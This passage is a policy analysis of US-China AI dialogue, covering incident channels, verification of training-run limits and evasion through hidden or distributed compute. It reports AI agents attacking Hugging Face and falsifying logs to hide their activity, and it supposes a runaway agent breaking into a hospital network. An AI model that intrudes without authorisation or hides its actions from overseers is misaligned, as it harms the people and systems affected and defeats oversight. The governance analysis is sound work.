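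*中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, describes a different plan. It reports that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of their next dialogue, within the trade mechanism, and that their teams had discussed the agenda and participants in person and online. The article names no official source for the date, and no public announcement has confirmed that the meeting took place.

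The trade talks made more visible progress. At the Beijing summit where they agreed to talk about AI, Trump and Xi also agreed to create a Board of Trade, which began work in late September. Its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, a little over six months after the summit, and discussed product rules and market access. China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting a day later, according to News' *China, US hold first farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

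AI is a harder subject than farm trade, where both governments know what they sell and which rules they dislike. Some secrecy would be reasonable if officials were discussing weaknesses in their models. But the governments could announce that a meeting took place, or say which agencies will answer the incident line, without revealing those weaknesses.

The presidents agreed in September to meet again at the G20 summit of major economies, due in December at Trump's golf club in Miami. Their officials have until then to turn "joint guardrails" into a text. The presidents' previous meetings in 2026 each produced an announcement about AI, so another is fairly likely. A list of incidents that both governments must report would be stronger evidence of progress than another statement about human control.

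### Which outcomes changed behaviour

Agreements to talk have led to talks. Biden and Xi's agreement in San Francisco led to talks in Geneva six months later, and Trump and Xi's agreement in Beijing led to talks in New York four months later. In both cases, officials who had not been meeting on AI began meeting because their presidents told them to. This is a real change, though holding a meeting requires very little of a government.

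There is no public sign that any of these rounds has changed how either country builds, tests or deploys AI. The nuclear statement most likely described existing practice. The Shenzhen commitment could require changes, but neither government has published an order, a law or even a shared definition to implement it. Bessent's planned exchange on testing is so far only an expectation in a speech, though it might eventually influence what laboratories do before they release a model.

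Washington acted alone in taking the firmest action of 2026, restricting foreign access to the AI models Mythos and Fable in June. It later lifted the controls on Fable but kept the stronger Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. China had no part in the decision and promised nothing in return. A government that fears a model can evidently act quickly without an agreement, at least when the developer is subject to its laws.

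The incident channel is harder to assess because its value depends on how it works in an emergency. If Chinese officials used it even once to ask about an American AI agent in a hospital network, and believed the answer, the meetings that led to it would have been worthwhile. No such use is publicly known. Until one occurs, the channel is best regarded as an agreement to build one, with its parts still unspecified.

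Beijing's willingness to keep talking may be the most significant change. It suspended several dialogues over Taiwan in 2022, but in November 2026 it objected to the chip rule and then received Trump with an honour guard and a flypast. Its reasons were probably mostly economic, since the two governments were also negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. The AI dialogue belongs to the same mechanism as the trade talks, so Beijing would have had to disrupt those talks to walk out of it. The AI dialogue would lose this protection if the trade truce collapsed, and in September the presidents had extended the truce by only two months.

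## Subjects on which rivals could cooperate, and how promises could be checked

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss AI but have not settled what they could usefully do about it. One way to find subjects for cooperation is to compare what institutions in each country have written for domestic readers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 such policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American.

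### What the two countries' documents have in common

In April 2024, the researchers collected regulations, standards, draft laws, company white papers and reports on new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells a domestic audience. They read every document line by line in its original language and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or method of governance it concerned. This gave them 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of the researchers then independently graded how closely the Chinese and American documents agreed on each subject, and discussed their differences until they settled on a grade.

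| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: most or all of the material agrees | Users lack information about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate: some agreement, with key differences | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
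| Weak: mostly different understandings or emphases | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps are mostly on points that nobody opposes, such as making AI reliable. Dangerous capabilities, the subject closest to catastrophe, got only a moderate grade. Documents from both countries mention chemical and biological weapons but treat them differently. The Biden administration wanted to know how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A Chinese state think tank tested models on hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee named chemical and biological weapons in one draft and removed them from a later one. There was some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but American documents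 discussed this far more.

Similar words can therefore hide different priorities. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Their evidence is also dated. Much of the American material came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The Chinese material predates the second and third versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, so it probably understates how seriously Chinese regulators now take loss of control over AI.

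### What experienced negotiators thought possible

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate twelve subjects, some of them from that comparison. Seven of the people were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six came from Track 2 talks or AI safety work. They gave each subject two scores from 1 to 5, one for the chance that official talks would make real progress (feasibility) and one for its value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

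The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance. One was nuclear risk, and the other was using new AI models to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects led:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
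- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, though the Track 2 group considered it more urgent. They disagreed mainly about feasibility, with the Track 2 group more hopeful about nearly every subject. Each group's experience may have misled it. The former officials remember agreements that failed, but many of those concerned trade secrets or military encounters, in which one government was accusing the other. People in Track 2 hear Chinese experts share their fears, but have never had to get a ministry to sign an agreement.

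The ranking is only rough, because it comes from thirteen people found through one former diplomat's contacts and their referrals. None of the seven officials had negotiated for China. Still, the ranking differs from the earlier comparison of documents, in which none of Kimmel's four leading subjects was a strong overlap. Three of the four concern attacks that terrorists or criminals could make on either country. Negotiators seem to care more about whether a danger threatens both countries than about whether the two governments describe it in the same terms.

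### Why some safety work is risky to share

China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). But the paper describes four reasons for governments to be more careful than universities. Joint work may make AI more capable everywhere, when one country would have preferred to keep the gain for itself. It may help the rival more than the country that shares. It may expose secrets; for example, estimating what AI-assisted hackers could do to a power grid requires knowing how the grid is defended. And it may let a dishonest partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software the two countries write together.

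Work on AI safety is often hard to separate from work on capability. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers need techniques that bring out its full abilities. Telling a model to "think step by step" is one such technique, and developers now build the instruction into some of their products. A laboratory that shared its best testing methods could therefore help a rival improve its models.

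The table shows how these risks apply to four kinds of work. Some of the dangers and starting points come from Bucknall and colleagues, and the rest come from applying their test.

| Work to share | Main danger | A safer place to start |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Inspectors learn about a site's hardware and defences; a partner plants a backdoor in the checking tool | Openly published tools that confirm facts both sides already know |
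| Incident data | A full account of how an agent escaped shows others how to repeat it | A common definition of an incident, and agreement on what to report |
| Security practice | Details reveal weaknesses in a laboratory's defences | General standards for protecting model weights |
| Evaluation methods | Techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities improve the rival's models | Tests for false or biased answers; research on whether tests are reliable |

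Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols, including incident and security standards, than on evaluations. A verification tool mostly confirms a claim someone has already made, while an evaluation can uncover something new about a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by scientists from several countries, however, also lists certain risk evaluations as work that rivals can share at little risk, along with verification and risk-management standards. That is probably right for tests of reliability. But negotiators who follow Kimmel's panel will want to discuss biological weapons and terrorists, and the tests for those dangers are among the most sensitive. Bessent's planned exchange on testing models before release could run into the same difficulty.

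Cooperation on security practices has an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and Americans were safer if nobody could misuse a Soviet bomb. Washington and Beijing both want to keep criminals from stealing powerful AI models. But each country's spies might want to steal the other's models, so an intelligence agency could prefer that foreign laboratories keep somewhat weak security. Standards for protecting weights would also do nothing about the many Chinese models whose weights are already public.

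### Checking a limit on large training runs

A promise that requires a government to give something up is harder to believe than a promise to exchange standards. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. A limit on large training runs is a useful example because training uses so much equipment. Suppose both governments promised that nobody in their countries would use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Biden's order required companies to report models trained with more than that, though a limit agreed today would probably have to be higher.

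Inspectors would have to check both that AI chips are being used as their owners declare and that there are no undeclared uses, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. Each government would therefore begin by declaring its chips, the data centres that hold them and the work they do. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. They could then concentrate on the sites large enough to matter.

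The next step resembles an audit. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If, for illustration, it runs at 40 per cent of that speed, a training run at the limit takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 10,000 chips working for 290 days. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 7.3 million chip-days a year. If inspectors can confirm that more than 4.4 million of those went to permitted work, too few are left for a forbidden run. But five such data centres with a million unexplained chip-days each would together have enough, so the audit has to cover the whole country.

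The hard part is confirming that the work being done is the work that was permitted. Inspectors could rerun a sample of it and compare the results, but they would need computers that both governments trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also describe a cruder method that needs no access to code. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

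Who makes the checking equipment matters as much as how it works. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification, which overlap so that one can catch what another misses:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

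Features for checking promises could give the most exact results if they were built into the chips. But most advanced chips are American designs, and Beijing has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors. China would probably find it easier to accept separate devices that both countries have examined. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one design, which monitors the connection between a data centre's chips and the outside world so that nobody has to trust the chips.

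Few of these methods for checking promises are ready. Baker and colleagues think states could use whistleblowers and interviews fairly soon, but they expect that cheaters could get around the chip features and devices until engineers make substantial progress.

### Where a cheat could hide

A government that wanted to break the limit would do better to use undeclared chips than to deceive inspectors at a monitored site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need the suspected country's permission from those that need little or none. Satellite photography is of the second kind, and can identify data centres by their distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, say it works reliably for sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In the example above, a site just below that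 size would need most of a year for a forbidden run, but twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could finish in about 29 days if they worked together without losing efficiency.

Spreading a training run across sites is getting easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which developers needed about a hundredth of the usual connection speed between chips, and warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), however, argues that although no single method would defeat a determined state, several together could, because a network of sites leaves purchase and payment records and the discovery of one site can expose the rest.

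Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first as forbidden runs come to need less equipment. The available figures support this conclusion. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It identified the sites of only 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. One per cent of the remaining 4.5 million could complete a forbidden run in about two months.

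New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory, and one Dutch company makes the essential machines. But two disputes between Washington and Beijing would make tracking harder. As China replaces Nvidia's chips with its own, inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. And a Chinese company that had bought smuggled chips could not declare them without admitting it, so an accurate count might require an amnesty from Washington.

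Inspectors who suspected a hidden site would want to visit it at short notice. The United States and Russia made short-notice visits to each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* But visiting a suspected site requires one government to accuse another. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, notes that states have historically not demanded such visits when a great power protected the suspect. It proposes that unusual signs of computing automatically trigger an inspection. Washington and Beijing might find that useful, since either could hesitate to make an accusation that endangered their trade truce. But a false alarm could then start a quarrel that neither had chosen.

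### A promise about military decisions

Inspectors have almost nothing to count when they check a promise to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither side's description of the Shenzhen commitment includes a measurable quantity. Bessent spoke of "major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, and Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control", according to the Xinhua wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

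The technology also leaves fewer traces than a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Software that lets a drone choose its own target can be small enough to run on the drone. A drone that waits for permission may look exactly like one that doesn't, and an engineer could change one into the other after inspectors left. Records of each attack might show that an officer had pressed a button, but they would also reveal how the military finds its targets, so no commander would willingly give them to a rival. Even complete records could not prove that the officer had thought about the decision, just as outsiders could not prove intent under the 2015 promise on cybertheft.

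Talks could still make the promise more definite. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) proposes an official dialogue on military AI that would build on the 2024 nuclear statement. It was written for Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear weapons agency, so the idea has some support inside the American security establishment. If each military explained who must authorise which kinds of attack, a later incident might show that one of them had broken its own rules, though neither could confirm that the other was following them.

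### How much each side would have to reveal

Verification may be too intrusive for either government to accept. An inspector who counts chips can also learn how a site is guarded and where its equipment is weak. American companies would fear that inspections would expose their models and their customers' data. Chinese officials would have the same fears about their own companies, and might also worry about exposing censorship rules or police work that runs on the same machines. Kimmel thinks China is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control depends on. The methods that could start soonest are hardly less intrusive. A whistleblower programme asks employees to report their own country's violations. China's Ministry of State Security would probably treat an engineer who did so as a spy, and an American who reported violations on a secret project might be treated little better.

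Ideally, a country could prove that it is following the rules while both sides' most important secrets stay safe, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could come close to this. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that disclose only what both sides have agreed in advance and never let confidential data leave the site, even in encrypted form. Inspectors would still have to visit to check that nobody had tampered with the wiring. The Open Skies Treaty applied the same principle to photography by letting members fly over one another's territory only with approved sensors that could show no more than an agreed level of detail.

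Beijing might find inspection more attractive if it brought access to chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if Washington could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could replace some of its blanket bans. A Chinese company might accept monitoring in return for better equipment. But if monitoring took place only in China, Beijing could reasonably call the arrangement another form of American control.

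Another answer to the objection is to choose promises that need little checking. A promise is self-enforcing if neither government would gain by breaking it, whatever the other did. Repairing open-source software comes close, because companies in both countries use the software and anybody can see the repair. That may be why the former officials rated it so highly. A government could still cheat, since its intelligence service could keep the most useful weaknesses to itself and nobody outside would know.

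Self-enforcing promises suit governments that distrust each other, but they change little, because each side would mostly have done the same thing anyway. A limit on training runs would change much more. In the assurance game, though, it would require each government to be confident that the other will show restraint. Neither has that confidence now, so inspection would have to provide it. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the necessary methods to take years to develop, so the two countries could keep easy promises now while their scientists worked together on ways to check harder ones. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together in the Joint Verification Experiment to test methods for monitoring nuclear explosions, and the results helped them make progress on arms control.

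## What a joint forum or incident channel needs in order to work

Verifying compliance with a limit on training runs may be years away, but the US and Chinese governments have already agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel. The dialogue and the channel can work despite the countries' distrust if the governments settle who takes part, what they discuss and what each must tell the other. Much of this is still undecided, as following a single alert from start to finish shows.

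### One alert, from a hospital to the other capital

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing gets into a Chinese hospital's network without being told to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both governments would probably want the channel to cover a similar case, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The company runs the agent and should notice first, but it may not. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates its agents' attack on Hugging Face to 11-13 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. The hospital's technicians could find the intruder days before the company does, but they would see traffic from American servers with no sign of who sent it.

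In China, the hospital would have to report the intrusion quickly under rules in force since November 2025, which give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident and most other network operators four. American rules for AI developers are patchier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. But the law counts loss of control mainly when it causes death or injury, so an American agent that only copied patient files might not qualify, and American officials might learn about it from Beijing. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

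Officials then have to decide whether the incident justifies a call. Triolo suggests a low threshold, which an agent would probably meet by gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. In the hospital example, officials would call as soon as Washington knew under Triolo's threshold, but might not call until equipment failed under Chan's. A low threshold could bring so many calls that officials stop taking them seriously, but a high one delays the call until the other country is already angry. To avoid both problems, the governments could have technical staff exchange routine notices about any break-in and keep urgent calls for break-ins at places on an agreed list. Xiao has proposed that the governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure, which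 could supply the list.

It may also be unclear which government should send the alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent described alerts about a serious incident involving a government's own models. That wording doesn't fit every case. AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers with roots in California detected a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent found no deliberate targeting and said the activity came from its evaluations of other companies' models. If such an agent entered an American hospital's computer systems, the company running it and the company that built the model might be in different countries. A better rule would be for the government that can stop the agent to send the alert.

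The first message could be short, because Chinese technicians would only need to know which addresses the agent was using, when it started, how to block it and which engineer to contact. A full account of the agent's methods could wait, because it might help other attackers. The hospital would also not want to describe its weaknesses to Washington. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

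Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the message, and its timing could matter more than its length. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators who have found the agent think there is an 80 per cent chance that it is a deliberate attack rather than an accident. If Washington denies involvement after Beijing complains, the denial should not change their estimate, because a guilty government would deny it too. But suppose Washington calls before Beijing has said anything and offers the company's records. If a government with a runaway agent would do this 60 per cent of the time, and a government behind an attack only 5 per cent, the probability of an attack falls from 80 to 25 per cent. An early call is therefore the most convincing, but Washington can't make one if the company takes a week to recognise its own agents.

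An honest company might also pass on false records, because its agent could have falsified the logs. VOA notes that the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity this way. The hospital's technicians could compare the company's records with their own, and ask the company to stop the agent at an agreed minute to see whether the traffic ended. If it did, that would show that the company controlled the agent at that point, but not who had started it.

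| Step | What public texts settle | What they leave undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nothing | Who must watch for runaway agents, and what records companies keep |
| Report to government | Each country's own rules; no joint rule | Whether a developer must report an agent that causes trouble abroad |
| Threshold | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents"; Bessent adds "serious" | Which incidents qualify |
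| The call | Either government can alert the other | Which office calls, which answers, and how soon |
| Disclosure | Nothing | What the caller must reveal, and how the receiver may use it |
| Judging the message | Nothing | What evidence the receiver can request, and what happens next |

### What earlier crisis lines show

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments agreed to set up a direct link the following June. The link used teleprinters rather than a telephone. Each government wrote in its own language, so the other had a text it could translate carefully. Operators exchanged regular test messages, so somebody was always at the machine.

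American and Soviet leaders first used the Moscow-Washington hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the area to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken the aircraft for the start of an American intervention. Moscow had little reason to trust Johnson, but Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could see where the aircraft went. An AI alert would similarly be easier to believe if it began with facts the receiver could check.

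The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 but did not agree on which events they had to report until 1971, when they committed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. This gives some support to officials who want to open an AI channel first and define incidents later, although a nuclear accident is much easier to recognise than a runaway AI agent.

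The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington called a spy balloon and Beijing called a civilian airship blown off course. The Pentagon requested a call between Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, and his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined. Its Defence Ministry later said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for talks. An AI incident could lead to the same dispute over whether an intrusion was deliberate, and the telephone link did not help settle that dispute in 2023.

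Beijing may have refused the call because it wanted to punish Washington, or because a Chinese minister could not speak before the leadership had decided what to say. American officials have often suggested a third reason, that China doesn't want to make American military operations near its coast safer by offering a reliable way to manage accidents. Beijing could similarly worry that a good incident line for AI would make American companies more relaxed about testing dangerous agents.

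The AI channel can avoid some of this by relying on duty officers instead of ministers. A duty officer can confirm that a message has arrived without conceding anything, whereas a minister who takes a call is making a political gesture. Xiao proposes starting with emergency contact points between agencies, which could later become a more formal crisis mechanism. Regular test messages, as on the Moscow line, would also show early if one side had stopped answering.

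Separate lines for AI incidents and military crises can also cause problems. Besides the AI channel, the governments plan a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as the Associated Press reported in September. An unexplained intrusion into a military hospital could be reported on either line, so the office running each line would need to know when to bring in the other.

### Who sits in the room

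Most commentators concluded from the 2024 Geneva talks that delegations need both senior officials and technical experts, but they disagree about what went wrong there. MacCarthy and Schonander describe an American technical team facing Chinese political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the channel failed to survive the change of president mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, Beijing needs to send different people, whereas the Asia Society's explanation implies that both governments do.

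Diplomats can negotiate an agreement but often cannot make other ministries follow it. China's Foreign Ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the talks for China, has more influence than the ministry, particularly over economic planning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has Trump's authority but only a small staff, and the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI. Both men can take issues to their leader, but neither runs an agency that tests models.

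The obvious American technical body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with companies. Its nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and institutes that does not test models itself, though several members do. The two are hard to pair because CAISI can speak for a government agency, while the association's members have no formal authority to negotiate. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to give a smaller group of these institutes real testing powers.

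There is a good case for including the security services. If an AI agent has broken into a hospital, the Chinese will want to know whether an American intelligence service sent it, and an engineer from CAISI can't answer that. But the services would also be the participants most eager to learn about the other country's defences. Asia Society doubts that the National Security Agency belongs in the early stages of the dialogue, despite its expertise. It is probably safest for security officials to stay in their capitals and help prepare answers while technical staff and a senior official attend the talks. Military officers should join when the subject is weapons. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, so the technical staff also need a fast way to alert them.

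### When leaders promise and agencies can't deliver

Asia Society argues that weak bureaucratic capacity can stop cooperation even when leaders want it. Each country needs an institution that combines technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and access to top leaders, but neither has one. The people who know most about testing models usually lack authority, and the people with authority can't evaluate the models. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap", a term Xiao also uses. Asia Society says that without agencies to carry out a promise, a leader's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

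Events at CAISI in 2026 would have made it hard for a Chinese official to find a stable American counterpart. In April the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. The order created a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but taking part was voluntary.

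In China, several bodies share responsibility for AI and check one another. The Cyberspace Administration regulates online services, the industry ministry handles technical standards, the two security ministries deal with cyber threats, and the military follows the technology through its own channels. Asia Society thinks Xi has deliberately balanced the portfolios of senior leaders instead of putting one of them in charge of AI. This division of responsibility could leave Chinese negotiators in New York or Shenzhen unable to speak for the relevant agencies.

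Asia Society suggests that capacity may be a more immediate limit than distrust, though it does not claim that capacity matters more in general. Recent events partly support this. Naming an office to answer the incident channel would reveal few secrets and concede almost nothing, so it should have been easy if distrust were the only problem. Yet on 17 November, nearly two months after the Washington summit, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel. But the governments may have named the offices privately, or may not care enough to name them.

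According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington ordered the restrictions on Mythos and Fable three days after Anthropic released Fable. This suggests that the US government can act quickly. But a joint alert needs several agencies in each country to do their part, while a single department can issue a ban. Bureaucratic weakness and distrust may also reinforce each other. Officials who expect the talks to fail have little reason to build an office for them, and the talks are more likely to fail without one.

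Time is also short, because Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and Trump has about two years left in office. The next administration could drop the channel as easily as Trump's dropped Biden's dialogue, unless permanent staff are running it by then.

### Whether to discuss chips

MacCarthy and Schonander want the safety talks to exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on Chinese open-source models. Chris McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, also thinks the talks should leave them out. Excluding these subjects protects the safety agenda from a dispute that could take up all the available time. It also suits Washington, which can keep the controls without defending them. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask why the talks cover China's conduct but exclude American restrictions.

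In a post before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television suggested a different dividing line, according to the Center for American Progress. It asked both sides to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. It also said that Washington should prove its rules apply equally to American companies before asking China to restrict models. The distinction would be useful if officials could agree on it, but they already disagree about whether chip controls address a security threat or are part of technological competition.

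Officials could discuss chip rules in the trade talks and reserve separate sessions for safety. They might still agree to explain how a new restriction affects safety work, for instance if it stops Chinese researchers from testing a model. Xiao suggests that governments avoid imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, which still went ahead. So a badly timed restriction does not necessarily end talks, though it probably makes officials less willing to share sensitive information.

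### Whether companies should take part

Companies have the records and engineers that an incident channel would rely on. Companies in the two countries can also help each other despite the rivalry. According to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agents at Hugging Face. The Center for American Progress wants a joint working group to include companies and non-governmental safety groups. It also suggests that American officials brief the Chinese on the Hugging Face incident and let them ask questions, which would be hard to do well without OpenAI.

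Companies have reasons not to disclose incidents. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which they already struggle to build abroad. American companies have to worry about investors and lawsuits. Reuters reported that Washington had floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information on AI-linked attacks. That could speed up technical exchanges, but a company would have to decide whether to report its own failure to a foreign competitor. It makes more sense to require companies to report to their own governments, and to bring in their engineers when an incident needs explaining.

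Existing restrictions limit who can take part. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has one of China's stronger groups of model evaluators, but the US government put it on an export blacklist in 2025, and Asia Society expects that to make its participation awkward. Chinese researchers also say they need access to a model to judge its safety, which officials in Washington tend to hear as a request for American technology. The two sides could begin with a model already public, such as one of China's open-weight models, and compare how their engineers test it.

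### Five proposals for the dialogue

Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five things the governments could produce. Its wider aim was to discuss slowing the development of the most advanced AI.

| Proposal | What the governments had publicly agreed by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | An incident channel, with no published threshold or staffing |
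| A definition of a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing AI | No definition |
| A regular working group on testing and pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue due in November, with no public commitment to discuss pacing |
| A declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public | No declaration |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | Separate accounts of their talks; no joint text on loss of control |

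The governments have come closest to adopting the proposals that require the least agreement on substance. The definition would be the most useful of the rest, because both the channel and any future limit would depend on it. It may also be the hardest to write, because Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many different senses, as Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out. Officials could instead start by agreeing on whether the Hugging Face attack, the Australian data portal and the hospital case would each qualify.

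On research, the Center for American Progress argues that keeping a better method of controlling AI secret brings no lasting advantage, because everyone suffers if another country's model escapes. It thinks the United States might publish such work even if China did not, because Chinese developers could use it to make their models safer. Publishing would then be worthwhile whatever the other side did, which avoids the problem of the assurance game. But methods that make a model follow instructions also make it a better product, and perhaps a better weapon. Each government would therefore want to review what it published, and a broad exception for national security could leave little to share.

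### Track 2 talks and wider forums

Participants in unofficial talks have agreed more than the two governments have on which AI risks to worry about. Asia Society notes that the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua dean, signed statements on red lines for AI alongside Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, is the most active link between the two countries' safety researchers. Some Chinese participants are also close to government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, so ideas from these meetings can reach officials, though he can't make commitments on their behalf.

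The American side has made less use of this network. Asia Society finds that US officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community even when both attended the same international events. For Track 2, Xiao says researchers need to know that attending a good-faith technical meeting will not cause trouble with later travel or academic exchanges, and recommends meeting online or in third countries. A neutral venue alone won't solve the problem, because a Chinese scientist may fear questions at home as well as at an American airport.

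China's participation in wider forums has varied with the subject. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, China and the United States both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group without China backed government testing of new models. A year later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also started without China. China therefore helped endorse general principles but was left out of the technical work, where an incident channel would need common methods. Its exclusion protected sensitive test results but left the two countries' evaluators without a regular place to meet. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States refused.

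The wider forums have since begun to divide. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, compares two new groups with NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Pax Silica, led by Washington, has 26 signatories and aims to secure AI supply chains. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has grown from 29 members to 37. The comparison is overstated, as the editorial partly acknowledges, because Pax Silica is non-binding and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Australia signed a Pax Silica declaration in November and days later agreed to hold an AI dialogue with Beijing.

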